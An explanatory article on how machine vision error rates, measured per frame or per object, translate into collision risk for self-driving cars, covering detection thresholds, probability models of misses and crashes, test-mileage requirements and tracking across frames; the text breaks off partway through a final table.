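# Why error rates of machine vision systems matter differently for safety-critical uses such as self-driving cars

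## What a vision error rate measures and what a car does with it

Machine vision, or computer vision, is the branch of artificial intelligence that extracts information from images. A vision program takes in a photograph, a video or similar sensor data and produces a description, such as the name of an animal, the outline of a tumour or the position of every vehicle on a stretch of road. Most of these programs learn from examples that people have labelled. Developers then test the program on other labelled images, and its error rate is the share of answers that are wrong.

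A use of machine vision is safety-critical when an error can injure or kill someone, as it can in a self-driving car. The car's *perception system* uses data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) to describe the road and the objects around the vehicle, typically five to thirty times a second. Each image or sensor sweep is a *frame*. An error in one image out of a hundred would hardly bother the owner of a photo library. Whether a car can tolerate the same rate depends on which objects the system gets wrong, for how long and in what traffic, and the percentage doesn't measure any of these.

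### From naming a picture to locating a pedestrian

The simplest vision task is image classification, in which a program determines whether an image contains an object of a given class. *Object Recognition*, a chapter of a computer vision textbook from MIT, describes two common scores. Top-1 accuracy is the percentage of images for which the program ranks the true label first, and top-5 accuracy is the percentage for which it ranks the true label in the top five.

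For much of the 2010s, researchers tracked progress by top-5 error on ImageNet, a contest with photographs from 1,000 classes. The winning error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, according to Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reported error rates of 5.1% for one trained annotator and about 12% for a second. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported a program at 4.94%, below both. That paper also said the result did not show that machine vision was better than human vision in general. A major source of human error was fine distinctions, such as those among the contest's 120 kinds of dog, which matter little to a driver.

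According to the MIT chapter, a navigation system cannot decide what to do if its only input is that there is a person somewhere in the image. Object detection also provides the location. For each object, the detector outputs a class, a tight bounding box, and a confidence score. Detectors for driving usually place the box in three dimensions and add a heading and a speed.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, distinguishes four kinds of sensing mistake. Two of these are the *miss*, or false negative, when the system does not report a real object, and the *false alarm*, or false positive, when it reports an object that does not exist. Both occur on real roads. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) cites missed detections at several operators and phantom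 braking in Tesla's camera-based driver-assistance system.

In the remaining two kinds of error, the system finds the object but gets something about it wrong. It may misjudge the object's position or speed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car travelling at 30 metres a second with a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead. If that vehicle is in the car's lane and there is no room to change lanes, the car has to start braking at once, at 3 metres per second squared or more. If the vehicle is on the roadside, the car does not need to brake hard. The two positions may be only five metres apart, so an error of about 3% of the distance, which would look excellent in a table of results, could be enough to confuse them.

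The fourth kind of error is assigning the wrong meaning to an object, such as the wrong colour to a traffic light. In October 2025 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, listed 18 complaints and one media report about Tesla cars at intersections with the company's FSD software engaged. Some alleged that the car failed to stay stopped at a red light, or failed to detect and display the correct signal. These allegations do not establish how often the perception system was at fault, since a car can also run a red light when its software identifies the colour correctly but plans badly.

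### Precision, recall and the detection threshold

A tester scoring a detector needs a rule for when a reported box matches a real object. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the labelled box around a pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector's box is the same size but sits 10 pixels to the right. The boxes share 3,000 square pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6, which passes the common threshold of 0.5. With a shift of 20 pixels, the IoU drops to 0.33, so the tester records a miss and a false alarm even though the detector responded to the pedestrian.

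For a street image with four pedestrians, a detector might propose six boxes, with confidence scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.20. The boxes at 0.70 and 0.40 match nobody, and the other four match one pedestrian each. The developer has to choose a confidence threshold, and the system discards any box that scores below it. *Precision* is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and *recall* is the share of real objects that the system detects.

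| Threshold | Boxes reported | False alarms | Misses | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 67% | 100% |

Every row uses the same detector with a different threshold, and lowering the threshold replaces misses with false alarms. If a miss does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the three settings cause 20, 11 and 2 units of harm, so the lowest threshold is best. The order reverses if a false alarm does ten times as much harm as a miss.

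If the confidence score is a true probability *p* that the object exists (raw scores often are not), reporting the object is worthwhile when *p* times the harm from a miss exceeds (1 − *p*) times the harm from a false alarm. The best threshold is therefore the harm from a false alarm divided by the sum of the two harms. This gives 0.5 when both errors are equally harmful and 0.01 when a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm.

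A car's developer cannot simply set the threshold as low as possible, because false alarms on the road can also hurt people. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe the dangerous case, in which a fast-moving car brakes hard for nothing with another vehicle behind it. The harm from a false alarm thus depends on the traffic, and a threshold that suits an empty street may be wrong on a crowded motorway. *RipBench* (2026), a benchmark for spotting rip currents in the sea, makes a simpler compromise by keeping, for each model, the threshold with the best F2 score, which combines precision and recall but gives recall more weight.

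The standard benchmark score doesn't require choosing a threshold. *Average precision* is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold falls. In the street example, precision is 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.67 at the points where the detector finds the first, second, third and fourth pedestrian, and the average of those values is 0.85. *Mean average precision* (mAP) repeats the calculation for every object class and averages the results. A detector that scores 0.85 for pedestrians and 0.55 for cyclists has an mAP of 0.70. This number is convenient for ranking detectors, but it covers a range of thresholds, while a car on the road runs at particular ones.

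Driving benchmarks also adapt the matching rule. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), a public set of driving recordings from Boston and Singapore, matches objects by the distance between their centres on the ground, with limits from half a metre to four metres. It uses distance because pedestrians and bicycles have such small footprints that a slight error in position can leave no overlap.

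### What happens to an error after detection

*MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) explains that most automated vehicles perceive, plan and act in sequence. The perception system builds a model of the surroundings, the planner uses it to choose a manoeuvre, and the last stage turns the manoeuvre into steering, throttle and braking. Because the planner relies only on the model, if a pedestrian is missing from it, the planner computes a path as though the road were clear.

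Tracking comes between detection and planning, and links objects across frames. A tracker matches each new detection to an object already in the car's model of its surroundings, estimates the object's speed from successive positions, and can keep it in the model briefly when a detection drops out. The nuScenes rules let a tracker use all sensor data since the start of the scene, but limit a detector to the last half second.

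An error in a single frame may change nothing. The Mobileye system makes a new decision every 100 milliseconds, and a car travelling at 30 metres a second covers three metres in that time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a slower vehicle 100 metres ahead that the sensors miss once and detect at the next attempt, and they judge that nobody in the car would notice the difference. If the miss lasts twenty frames, the car covers 60 metres. It therefore helps to count *miss events* as well as frames. A miss event is an unbroken run of frames, of any length, in which the system misses the same object.

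Oboril and colleagues call an error *safety-relevant* only if it changes the planner's safety decision, either by causing an unnecessary emergency manoeuvre or by preventing one that was needed. A phantom object in the next lane, outside the car's path, may have no effect. The same test applies to wrong distances and speeds. A vehicle that is closer or slower than the system reports poses the same danger as a missed one, because the planner treats an unsafe situation as safe.

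### The same 1% in a photo library and in a car

A rough formula brings these pieces together:

expected harm = number of decisions × error rate × share of errors that matter × average cost of each

Suppose someone uses a photo search tool to find pictures of a dog among 10,000 photographs, and the classifier is wrong about 1% of them, or 100. Even if every error adds five seconds of scrolling, the user loses only a little over eight minutes. The user can see the results and correct them, and even the worst error does little more harm than the average one.

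A car's perception system running at 10 frames a second produces 36,000 descriptions an hour. At 99% accuracy per frame, 360 of them are wrong. Nearly all of these errors are harmless. The system might miss a parked van across the street for a tenth of a second, or briefly mistake a signpost on the far pavement for a pedestrian. But a rare exception can kill someone, so the third factor in the formula has to be tiny. Oboril and colleagues estimate that human drivers on German motorways have an accident with severe or fatal injuries about once in 130,000 hours. A car with 360 wrong frames an hour could match that only if no more than about one wrong frame in 47 million led to such an accident.

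*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) scored errors on two public driving datasets by the physical effort they would demand, such as the braking needed for a missed object or the speed lost to a phantom one. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the thresholds for a critical error. This supports the view that most errors are harmless, although the share depends on where the thresholds are set. Even an error above the threshold does not necessarily mean a collision. Kaul and colleagues propose the metrics for sorting failures and do not claim that they replace tests in which the vehicle acts on what it perceives.

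The formula also shows why a lower error rate may not make a car safer. A developer who eliminates 300 of the 360 wrong frames has cut the rate by more than four fifths, but if all 300 involved parked vans, the risk is about the same. An average also leaves out timing. The 360 frames could be scattered single frames, or one 36-second stretch in which the system misses the same cyclist.

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that self-driving took so long because "the cost of failure is too high", unlike in many other tasks. He described the work as a "march of nines": a demonstration that succeeds 90% of the time has reached the first nine, and each further nine takes the same amount of work. He roughly estimated that his team got through two or three nines in five years. With four nines, or 99.99% accuracy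 per frame, the car in the example would still have between three and four wrong frames an hour.

### Errors per image, per object, per hour and per mile

"99% accurate" is incomplete without a unit, such as objects or frames. An average labelled frame in nuScenes contains 7 pedestrians and 20 vehicles. If a detector misses each of them 1% of the time, independently, it misses at least one in about 24% of frames. Real misses cluster in difficult scenes, which lowers that figure. The number of objects also depends on the counting convention. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) reports roughly 122,000 objects in range over the 6,019 frames of the nuScenes validation set, or about 20 a frame. With 20 objects, the share of affected frames falls to 18%.

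The number of errors per hour depends on the frame rate. Each nuScenes camera records 12 frames a second and the lidar records 20, so an error rate of 1% per frame means 432 wrong frames an hour for a camera and 720 for the lidar. In both cases the output is wrong for 36 seconds of the hour.

Oboril and colleagues show how a single detector can have several very different error rates. They ran PointPillars, a lidar-based detector with a recall of around 90%, on 25,200 frames of recorded driving, equivalent to 1.4 hours. They then counted only the misses that could lead to severe injury, on the pessimistic assumption that the missed vehicle stood still and the car was travelling at the speed limit. They found three such events, totalling 17 frames. So the detector misses about 10% of objects, makes a severe miss in 0.07% of frames, and produces 12.1 such frames an hour (the paper prints "per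 second", but its own division gives a rate per hour) or 2.1 such events an hour. The last figure is uncertain because three events are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4 to 6 an hour.

Dividing an hourly rate by speed gives the rate per mile. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues start from a round figure of one death per million hours of human driving, which is one per 30 million miles at 30 miles an hour. At 60 miles an hour, the same hourly risk would be one per 60 million miles. The choice of unit can reverse the ranking of two systems. The nuScenes cars averaged 16 kilometres (10 miles) an hour, and at that speed 360 wrong frames an hour come to 36 a mile. A motorway system with 720 wrong frames an hour at 60 miles an hour would have twice as many per hour but only 12 per mile, a third as many.

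## How errors per image become collisions per hour

Developers measure perception errors per frame and collisions per hour of driving, so they need a way to convert one rate into the other. Several research groups have built probability models that start from a target average number of driving hours between collisions and calculate how many perception errors that target allows.

### How rare collisions have to be

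The human baseline mentioned earlier, one accident with severe or fatal injuries in about 130,000 (1.3 × 10⁵) hours, comes from German accident statistics. Oboril and colleagues used a speed of 100 kilometres an hour to convert the 252.8 billion kilometres driven on motorways in 2019 into about 2.5 billion hours, then divided the hours by 19,980 accidents. The result is a *mean time between failures* (MTBF), where a failure is a collision of a stated severity.

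Matching the average driver may not be enough. A German government ethics commission wrote in 2017 that licensing automated vehicles is justifiable only if it promises less harm than human driving. Oboril and colleagues suggest that a car should be 10 to 100 times better than a human, which they round to a mean time between failures of 10⁶ or 10⁷ hours.

Mobileye's 2017 target was far stricter. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues started from one death per million hours of human driving and assumed that society would accept machines only if they cut this rate a thousandfold, to 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour. They say that airbag fatality rates and aviation standards inspired the factor of a thousand, which they didn't derive from evidence about what people accept. They compare the resulting rate with the probability that a wing falls off an aircraft in mid-air. Civil aerospace rules require that a failure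 classed as catastrophic occur less than once in 10⁹ hours, according to *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023).

The German target includes severe injuries, while Mobileye's counts only deaths. Mobileye has also changed how it describes its aim. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) ask for an MTBF at least as good as human statistics. They add that the system should eliminate unreasonable risk, because the human average includes people who drive drunk or while texting. A self-driving car could match that average and still take risks that a careful driver would avoid.

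### The basic model: errors multiplied by dangerous situations

Oboril and colleagues call a perception error *Type I* if it makes the situation look more dangerous than it is, as a false alarm does, and *Type II* if it makes the situation look safer, as a miss does. Errors in estimating distance or speed can be of either type. The names come from statistics, where a Type I error is rejecting a true hypothesis (here, that the road ahead is safe) and a Type II error is failing to reject a false one.

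Neither type causes a collision by itself. A miss does no harm if the vehicle ahead is pulling away, and a phantom does little if nobody is following. The model therefore multiplies the rate of each type of error by the probability that the car is in a situation where such an error leads to a collision:

collision rate = (Type I rate × probability of a situation dangerous for Type I) + (Type II rate × probability of a situation dangerous for Type II)

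The MTBF is one divided by this rate. If a car makes 100 Type II errors in 1,000 hours and spends 20% of its time in situations where such an error causes a collision, the model predicts 20 collisions. The model treats errors as a Poisson process, in which they occur at random at a steady average rate. Each error then has the same chance of occurring in a dangerous situation, whatever happened before.

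Both factors can change with speed and road type. The full model calculates their product for each speed range, weights it by the share of driving time in that range, and adds the results.

Oboril and colleagues applied this to lane-following on German motorways, using HighD, a set of drone recordings of traffic. They left out false alarms because, at 130 kilometres an hour, a false alarm would have to last more than a second and cause continuous emergency braking to do serious damage. Even a one-second false alarm could cause a severe collision only if the following vehicle was less than 20 metres behind. For misses, they counted a situation as dangerous if the vehicle ahead was braking or if the car could reach it within five seconds.

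| Speed (km/h) | Share of driving time | Probability of a dangerous situation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 | 0.234 | 0.308 | 0.072 |
| 100–130 | 0.640 | 0.176 | 0.113 |
| 130–180 | 0.126 | 0.115 | 0.014 |
| All | 1.000 | | 0.199 |

The situation factor is therefore 0.199. (The paper gives 0.176 in one place, the value for the middle speed range, but its results use 0.199.) If the miss rate is the same at all speeds, the collision rate is 0.199 times the rate of *severe misses*, misses that could cause a collision with severe or fatal injuries. As a rule of thumb, the paper treats a collision as severe when the two vehicles' speeds differ by more than 30 kilometres an hour.

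Dividing each target rate by 0.199 gives the rate of severe misses that it permits:

| Target | Hours per collision | Hours per severe miss |
|---|---|---|
| Human baseline, German motorways | 1.3 × 10⁵ | 26,000 |
| About 10 times better | 10⁶ | 200,000 |
| About 100 times better | 10⁷ | 2 million |
| Mobileye, 2017 (deaths only) | 10⁹ | 200 million |

The last row is stricter than Mobileye's target requires, because it treats every severe collision as fatal.

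Traffic conditions relax the requirement only fivefold, since four out of five severe misses happen at a harmless moment. To match the human baseline, the perception system can make only one severe miss in about 930 million frames, which is 26,000 hours of driving at 10 frames a second.

### A worked example, and what to count

The same model can also estimate a collision rate from a detector's errors. The PointPillars detector described earlier made severe misses in 12.1 frames an hour. Multiplying this rate by 0.199 gives 2.4 collisions an hour, or one about every 1,500 seconds. Oboril and colleagues report almost the same result, 1,523 seconds.

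This calculation treats each missed frame as a separate chance of a collision. But the 17 missed frames it counts come from only three miss events, and missing a vehicle for six frames would not cause six collisions with it. Counting events instead gives one collision every 2.3 hours.

Counting events gives a miss of a tenth of a second the same weight as one of ten seconds, while counting frames does not distinguish one long miss from many short ones. A complete model would need both the number of misses and the length of each, but Oboril and colleagues left the lengths to future work.

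With only three events, the 95% interval is also wide, from about one collision in 0.8 hours to one in 11 hours.

None of these figures describes a current self-driving car. PointPillars is an academic design from 2019, run here on lidar data alone. The recordings came from a dataset by the ride-hailing company Lyft because no public motorway dataset was large enough, but the situation factor came from motorway traffic. The example is still useful for its method and for the size of the gap it shows. Even when counted by events, this detector falls short of the human baseline by a factor of about 55,000.

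### Whether misses and danger occur together

The multiplication is correct only if a miss is just as likely at a dangerous moment as at any other, which is doubtful. A detector can miss a vehicle only when one is present, and a severe miss requires the vehicle to be close, so misses tend to happen in the traffic that makes them dangerous. Bad weather can also make both detection harder and driving more hazardous.

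Suppose a car spends 95% of its time in dry weather, where it makes one severe miss per 1,000 hours and is in a dangerous situation 18% of the time. It spends the other 5% in heavy rain, where it makes 20 severe misses per 1,000 hours and is in a dangerous situation 56% of the time. Averaged over all driving, the car makes 1.95 severe misses per 1,000 hours and the situation factor is 0.199, so the model predicts 0.39 collisions per 1,000 hours. Calculating each kind of weather separately and adding the results gives 0.73, almost twice as many.

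The situation factor of 0.199 can be too low by at most about five times, because there cannot be more collisions than severe misses, even if every severe miss occurred at a dangerous moment. In that worst case, matching the human baseline would require no more than one severe miss per 130,000 hours, instead of one per 26,000. The measured miss rate, however, can be too low by any factor. If the test recordings contained no heavy rain, the developer in the example would measure 1 miss per 1,000 hours instead of 1.95 and could not detect the mistake from the data.

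The situation factor also depends on the car. HighD records human drivers, and Oboril and colleagues acknowledge that an automated vehicle may behave quite differently and meet more or fewer dangerous situations. Putze and colleagues make the same objection to ISO 21448, the international standard for hazards that arise from the limits of a system's design rather than from faults such as a broken part. An example in the standard takes the probability of meeting a dangerous scenario from field data, as if it depended only on the road. But a car whose route planner favours motorways will spend more time behind trucks, which raises the risk from a load falling off one.

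The assumption that speed doesn't affect the miss rate is another weak point. A faster car has to detect vehicles from farther away, where they are harder to detect. Oboril and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that a car should never drive so fast that its safety distance exceeds the range of its sensors. The model therefore works only if the car's planner enforces this limit.

### What happens after a miss

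Missing another vehicle in a dangerous situation does not always lead to a collision. The system may detect the vehicle a second later and brake in time, or the other vehicle may speed up. *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (Popov, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022), a paper from City, University of London and Intel, includes these outcomes by following the car through a series of states.

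The car starts in normal conditions. When a hazard appears, the perception system either recognises it at once or overlooks it. An overlooked hazard can disappear, cause an accident, or be recognised late, in which case an accident is still possible. The model assigns a probability to each branch and a random duration to each state, then calculates how likely the car is to have an accident within a given number of hours.

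The researchers used HighD to estimate how often hazards occur, again with the limit of five seconds to a collision. At 100 to 130 kilometres an hour, a hazard began on average 18 seconds after the previous one ended, and lasted about four seconds. That comes to roughly 160 hazards an hour, or 1.5 million in 9,100 hours, which is a little over a year of non-stop driving. The model gives an accident probability of almost 2% over this period if the system misses one hazard in 10,000, and about 8% if it misses five. A human driver at the German baseline rate would have about a 7% chance of a severe accident in the same time.

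These results depend heavily on the probability that a hazard recognised late leads to an accident, which nobody measured. Popov and colleagues assumed it was one or two in 10,000. If a system misses one hazard in 10,000, it overlooks about 146 in 9,100 hours. If one in 10,000 of those leads to an accident, the total risk over that time is about 1.5%, close to the model's result. Oboril and colleagues in effect set the same probability to one, since they define a dangerous situation as one where an error will cause a collision. The 146 overlooked hazards would then mean a collision every 62 hours. The true probability must lie between these values, and it depends on how far away the vehicle is and how long the miss lasts.

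The City model is least convincing in how it treats duration. Changing the average length of a miss from 0.8 to 3.2 seconds did not visibly change the accident probability, and neither did making delays ten times longer. The paper concludes that developers do not need to estimate the delay precisely. But the model gives every late detection the same chance of an accident, however late it comes, so it could hardly have produced any other result. A car at 120 kilometres an hour travels about 27 metres in 0.8 seconds and 107 metres in 3.2 seconds.

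A more robust finding is that even a tiny failure rate in the car's response to correctly recognised hazards is enough to cause accidents, because there are so many of these hazards. With 1.5 million hazards, one wrong response in a million means more than one expected accident, and the model gives a probability of an accident above 80%. Better perception would not prevent these accidents, because the car has already perceived the hazard. False alarms made almost no difference, but the model assumed that at most one in 100,000 would cause an accident.

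A later version of the model, in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025), separates fast from slow driving and intersections from the roads between them. It classes accidents above 15 metres a second as serious and the rest as minor. When the perception system could fail in only one kind of driving at a time, the same miss probability caused more serious accidents between intersections than at them, but more minor, low-speed accidents at intersections. The paper suggests that developers improve perception first for fast driving between intersections, then for fast driving through them. A detector with a single miss rate could therefore pose quite different risks on two routes.

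This version gave a 0.1% probability of a serious accident in 9,100 hours when the system overlooked one hazard in 1,000. That is much lower than the 2022 result, despite a higher miss probability. The two versions use different recordings and definitions of a hazard, and many of the accident rates are again assumptions, so the models are better for comparing designs under the same assumptions than for predicting how often a particular car will crash.

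### Errors that come in runs and change with the weather

In *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017) argue that a simple Poisson model fails for sensors because it assumes that an error in one frame does not affect the chance of an error in the next, and that the error rate stays constant.

Low sun, a gust of rain or an object that reflects little light can cause errors in many frames in a row. The Munich model therefore has separate rates for runs of at least one wrong frame, at least two, and so on. It calculates each rate by multiplying the previous one by the probability that a run of that previous length continues. If 100 runs begin each hour and each has an 80% chance of continuing at every new frame, about 13 of them reach ten frames. A developer can choose the length at which an error becomes dangerous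 and use the rate for runs of at least that length. The model thus accounts for how long errors last, a problem Oboril and colleagues left open, but measuring the rate of long runs takes much more data because they are rarer.

Changes over minutes or hours, such as the weather, need a different correction. In the model, the average error rate is the rate in each kind of weather, weighted by how often that weather occurs. In a region with snow 5% of the time, a sensor that makes 100 times as many errors in snow as in other weather will make 84% of its errors in snow. A test drive in summer would then underestimate the average rate by a factor of six. Berk and colleagues propose dividing the test hours in proportion to the local weather, so a result from one region may not hold in another.

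The City models describe the consequences of a missed hazard but use simple assumptions about errors. The Munich model, by Berk and colleagues, describes errors in more detail and covers several sensors whose errors may coincide, but it leaves the developer to decide which errors are safety-relevant.

### Linking a detector's test results to a crash

To argue that a vehicle is safe enough, a manufacturer writes a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence for each claim. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) noticed a gap in existing safety cases between claims about components and claims about the whole vehicle. One published template gave the example claims that a vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles and that a detector identifies traffic lights correctly in 87% of images, but it did not explain how the detector's accuracy supported the claim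 about crashes.

A template called ISCaP links detector errors to crashes through a chain of probabilities. For each dangerous scenario, it multiplies three numbers: the probability that the scenario occurs, the probability that the detector then makes a hazardous pattern of errors, and the probability that this pattern leads to a crash. The sum over all scenarios must stay below the limit for the vehicle.

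Salay and colleagues analyse one scenario, in which a car drives at up to 40 kilometres an hour towards a stopped vehicle. The detector is again PointPillars, running at 10 frames a second. They calculated that, in the worst case, interrupting the braking for 0.48 seconds, or five frames, would cause a crash. The tracker keeps a vehicle in the car's model until the detector has missed it in nine consecutive frames. A crash therefore requires at least 14 missed frames during the approach, which lasts at most 55 frames.

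Next, they found that the detector missed the vehicle ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5% of 67 frames from crowded scenes. To allow for sampling error, they raised these rates to upper limits of 6.7% and 11.0%. If misses are independent from frame to frame, the probability of 14 or more misses in 55 frames is at most 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ in ordinary scenes and 2.06 × 10⁻³ in crowded ones. Weighting these probabilities by how common each kind of scene is gives about 10⁻⁴ per approach.

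Finally, they assumed that the car meets a stopped vehicle at every intersection, once every 500 metres, and that every hazardous pattern causes a crash. This gives an upper limit of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per frame. At 36,000 frames an hour, the limit is 0.008 crashes an hour, or about one every 126 hours.

A detector that misses the vehicle ahead in one frame out of 20 can have a much lower crash rate than its error rate suggests, because a crash requires many misses. But the calculated crash rate should be treated with caution, because almost 90% of it comes from crowded scenes, where the detector was tested on only 67 frames. The detector performed slightly better in these scenes, but the upper limit for them is high because the sample is so small. Collecting more data would therefore be the easiest way to improve the safety case.

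The other problem is the assumption that errors in different frames are independent, which Salay and colleagues say is reasonable for typical cars but not for unusual ones. If the detector fails to recognise an unusual car once, it will probably fail in every later frame too. Suppose one stopped vehicle in 10,000 is of a kind that the detector never recognises. These vehicles would add 10⁻⁴ to the risk per approach, doubling the calculated figure, but would hardly change the average miss rate per frame.

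A shortcut is to estimate collisions from their statistical relationship with detection scores, without modeling the chain of causes between them. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) does this for an intersection with 20,000 vehicles a day, which would have about 11 collisions a year with human drivers. It assumes that automated vehicles would lower this number and uses linear regression to estimate the further benefit if vehicles also shared sensor data. In one version, an improvement of 7.5 points in a safety-weighted detection score lowers the estimate from 7.67 to 3.32 collisions a year.

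This estimate is much weaker than one from a causal model. To measure how much collision numbers vary, the paper's regression uses the random variation expected in any yearly count, which would exist even if perception never changed. The calculation also leaves out how the better score prevents a crash.

### How many hours without a collision are enough

A manufacturer could try to avoid all these assumptions by driving the car and counting collisions, but a safe car has very few. A car with a true collision rate λ has a probability e^(−λT) of driving for T hours without a collision. This probability falls to 5% when λT is about 3. So if a car has no collisions in T hours, its rate is below about 3/T with 95% confidence. An annex of ISO 21448 uses the same calculation to set test times.

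| MTBF to demonstrate | Hours needed without a failure | Time for 1,000 cars driving non-stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10⁵ hours | 390,000 | 16 days |
| 10⁶ hours | 3 million | 4 months |
| 10⁷ hours | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| 10⁹ hours | 3 billion | 340 years |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues similarly prove, in their Lemma 1, that if a car has an accident with probability p in each hour, driving it for 1/p hours cannot reliably distinguish it from a car that never has accidents. The probability of seeing no accident in that time is (1 − p)^(1/p), which is at least e⁻², or 13.5%, for any p below 0.1, and close to 37% for very small p. Testing for 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour would therefore take more than 10⁹ hours, which is 30 billion miles at 30 miles an hour. By the 3/T rule, 95% confidence would require 90 billion miles.

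Any collision during the test makes the test longer. Berk and colleagues calculated that a sensor needs 1.92 × 10⁷ hours without a safety-relevant error to show a rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour with 95% probability. If one error occurs in that time, the test only supports a rate below 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The 3/T rule would require 3 × 10⁷ error-free hours, but they used a Bayesian method, whose result depends partly on the assumptions made before the test.

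They also warn against reading "95% confidence" as a 95% chance that a particular system is safe. Suppose only 20% of the systems that manufacturers test meet the safety target, and half of those pass the test. If 5% of the unsafe systems also pass, then for every 100 systems tested, 10 safe and 4 unsafe ones would be approved. Almost 30% of the approved systems would be unsafe.

Testing for severe misses takes less time than testing for collisions. Under the basic model, an MTBF of 10⁶ hours allows one severe miss per 200,000 hours, which testers could show in 600,000 hours instead of 3 million. But this reduction depends on the situation factor of 0.199, and Putze and colleagues argue that a manufacturer has to validate every such factor for its own system.

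Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also point out that changing a single line of the planning software would mean starting the test again, since the change might have introduced a new fault. They add that miles driven on empty roads are weak evidence of safety. They propose instead checking the sensing system on about 10⁵ hours of recorded data, which can be enough for a target of 10⁻⁹ only if the car has separate sensing systems that rarely fail at the same time.

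## When repeated views and extra sensors reduce errors

Detectors miss far more objects than the targets in the previous section allow, but a car sees the same object in many frames as it approaches and can observe it with several kinds of sensor. The extra frames and sensors help to the extent that errors are *independent*, meaning that an error in one frame or sensor does not change the chance of an error in another. *Common-cause errors* share one cause, such as fog or an unfamiliar object, and so tend to occur together.

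### How a tracker adds up evidence

A tracker can treat every frame as evidence about whether an object exists. It starts from a prior probability *p* and works with the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which are zero at 50%, negative below it and positive above it. After each frame, Bayes' rule gives the update:

new log-odds = old log-odds + ln(probability of this output if the object exists ÷ probability of this output if it does not)

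Suppose a detector reports a real pedestrian in 90% of frames, and reports a phantom at an empty spot in 5% of frames. A detection then adds ln(0.90/0.05), or 2.89. A frame without a detection adds ln(0.10/0.95), or −2.25. If the prior probability of a pedestrian at that spot is 1%, three detections followed by two misses give these values:

| Output so far | Log-odds | Probability of a pedestrian |
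|---|---|---|
| None | −4.60 | 1% |
| 1 detection | −1.70 | 15% |
| 2 detections | 1.19 | 77% |
| 3 detections | 4.08 | 98% |
| 3 detections, 1 miss | 1.82 | 86% |
| 3 detections, 2 misses | −0.43 | 39% |

A single detection is weak evidence here because most spots contain no pedestrian, but three in a row make it almost certain that one is there. One miss after that hardly changes the estimate. The tracker must also keep an object's history. Before the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, Uber's test car discarded an object's earlier positions each time it reclassified the object, so it had to start predicting the object's path from scratch.

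Adding the terms is correct only if the detections in different frames are independent once we know whether the pedestrian is there. If a reflection on a wet road causes a false detection in one frame, it will probably cause one in the next. The second detection then provides almost no new information, but the tracker still adds 2.89 and assigns a high probability to a pedestrian who isn't there.

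### What filtering costs in time

Waiting for more evidence removes false alarms but delays the response to real objects. A simple filter might accept an object only after three detections in a row. If errors are independent between frames, this cuts the 5% false-alarm rate to 0.0125% for any three given frames. A detector with 90% recall needs 3.7 frames on average to produce three detections in a row, compared with 1.1 frames to produce one. At 10 frames a second, the filter adds a delay of about a quarter of a second, during which a car moving at 30 metres a second travels about 8 metres.

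The delay grows quickly as objects become harder to detect. At 50% recall, the filter raises the average wait from 2 frames to 14, which adds 1.2 seconds, during which the car travels 36 metres. A filter tuned on easy objects may therefore respond much too late to a pedestrian in dark clothes.

*LSRE* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a filter can reduce false alarms. Its program raises an alarm when a situation calls for special caution, such as a stopped school bus, roadworks or an approaching emergency vehicle. The program gives each frame a safety score. The alarm starts when the score falls to a lower threshold and stops when it rises to an upper one. While the score is between the two, the alarm stays as it was, so small fluctuations do not switch it on and off.

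In 30 minutes of simulated driving without any such hazard, the filter cut the share of frames with a false alarm from 8.29% to 0.98%. At 10 frames a second, that is a drop from about 1,490 frames to 176. The remaining false alarms still add up to 35 seconds per hour of driving.

Cheng and colleagues report that alarms came on average 2.5 seconds before the annotated start of a hazard. Their program predicts the next five seconds, so this figure reflects both the warning time gained from prediction and any delay from the filter, which they did not measure separately. They tested the filter on a risk alarm, and a filter on an object detector might remove a different share of false alarms.

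### Ten frames of the same object

If a detector misses each object in 10% of frames, and misses are independent from frame to frame, the probability of missing an object in ten consecutive frames is 0.1¹⁰, or 10⁻¹⁰. At ten frames a second, even this mediocre detector would almost never miss an object for a full second.

Now suppose one object in a thousand is of a kind the detector never recognises, perhaps an overturned truck or a person in a costume. The detector handles the other 999 as before.

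| Frames | Probability of missing all, independent | Probability of missing all, with 1 unrecognisable object in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1009 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.011 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
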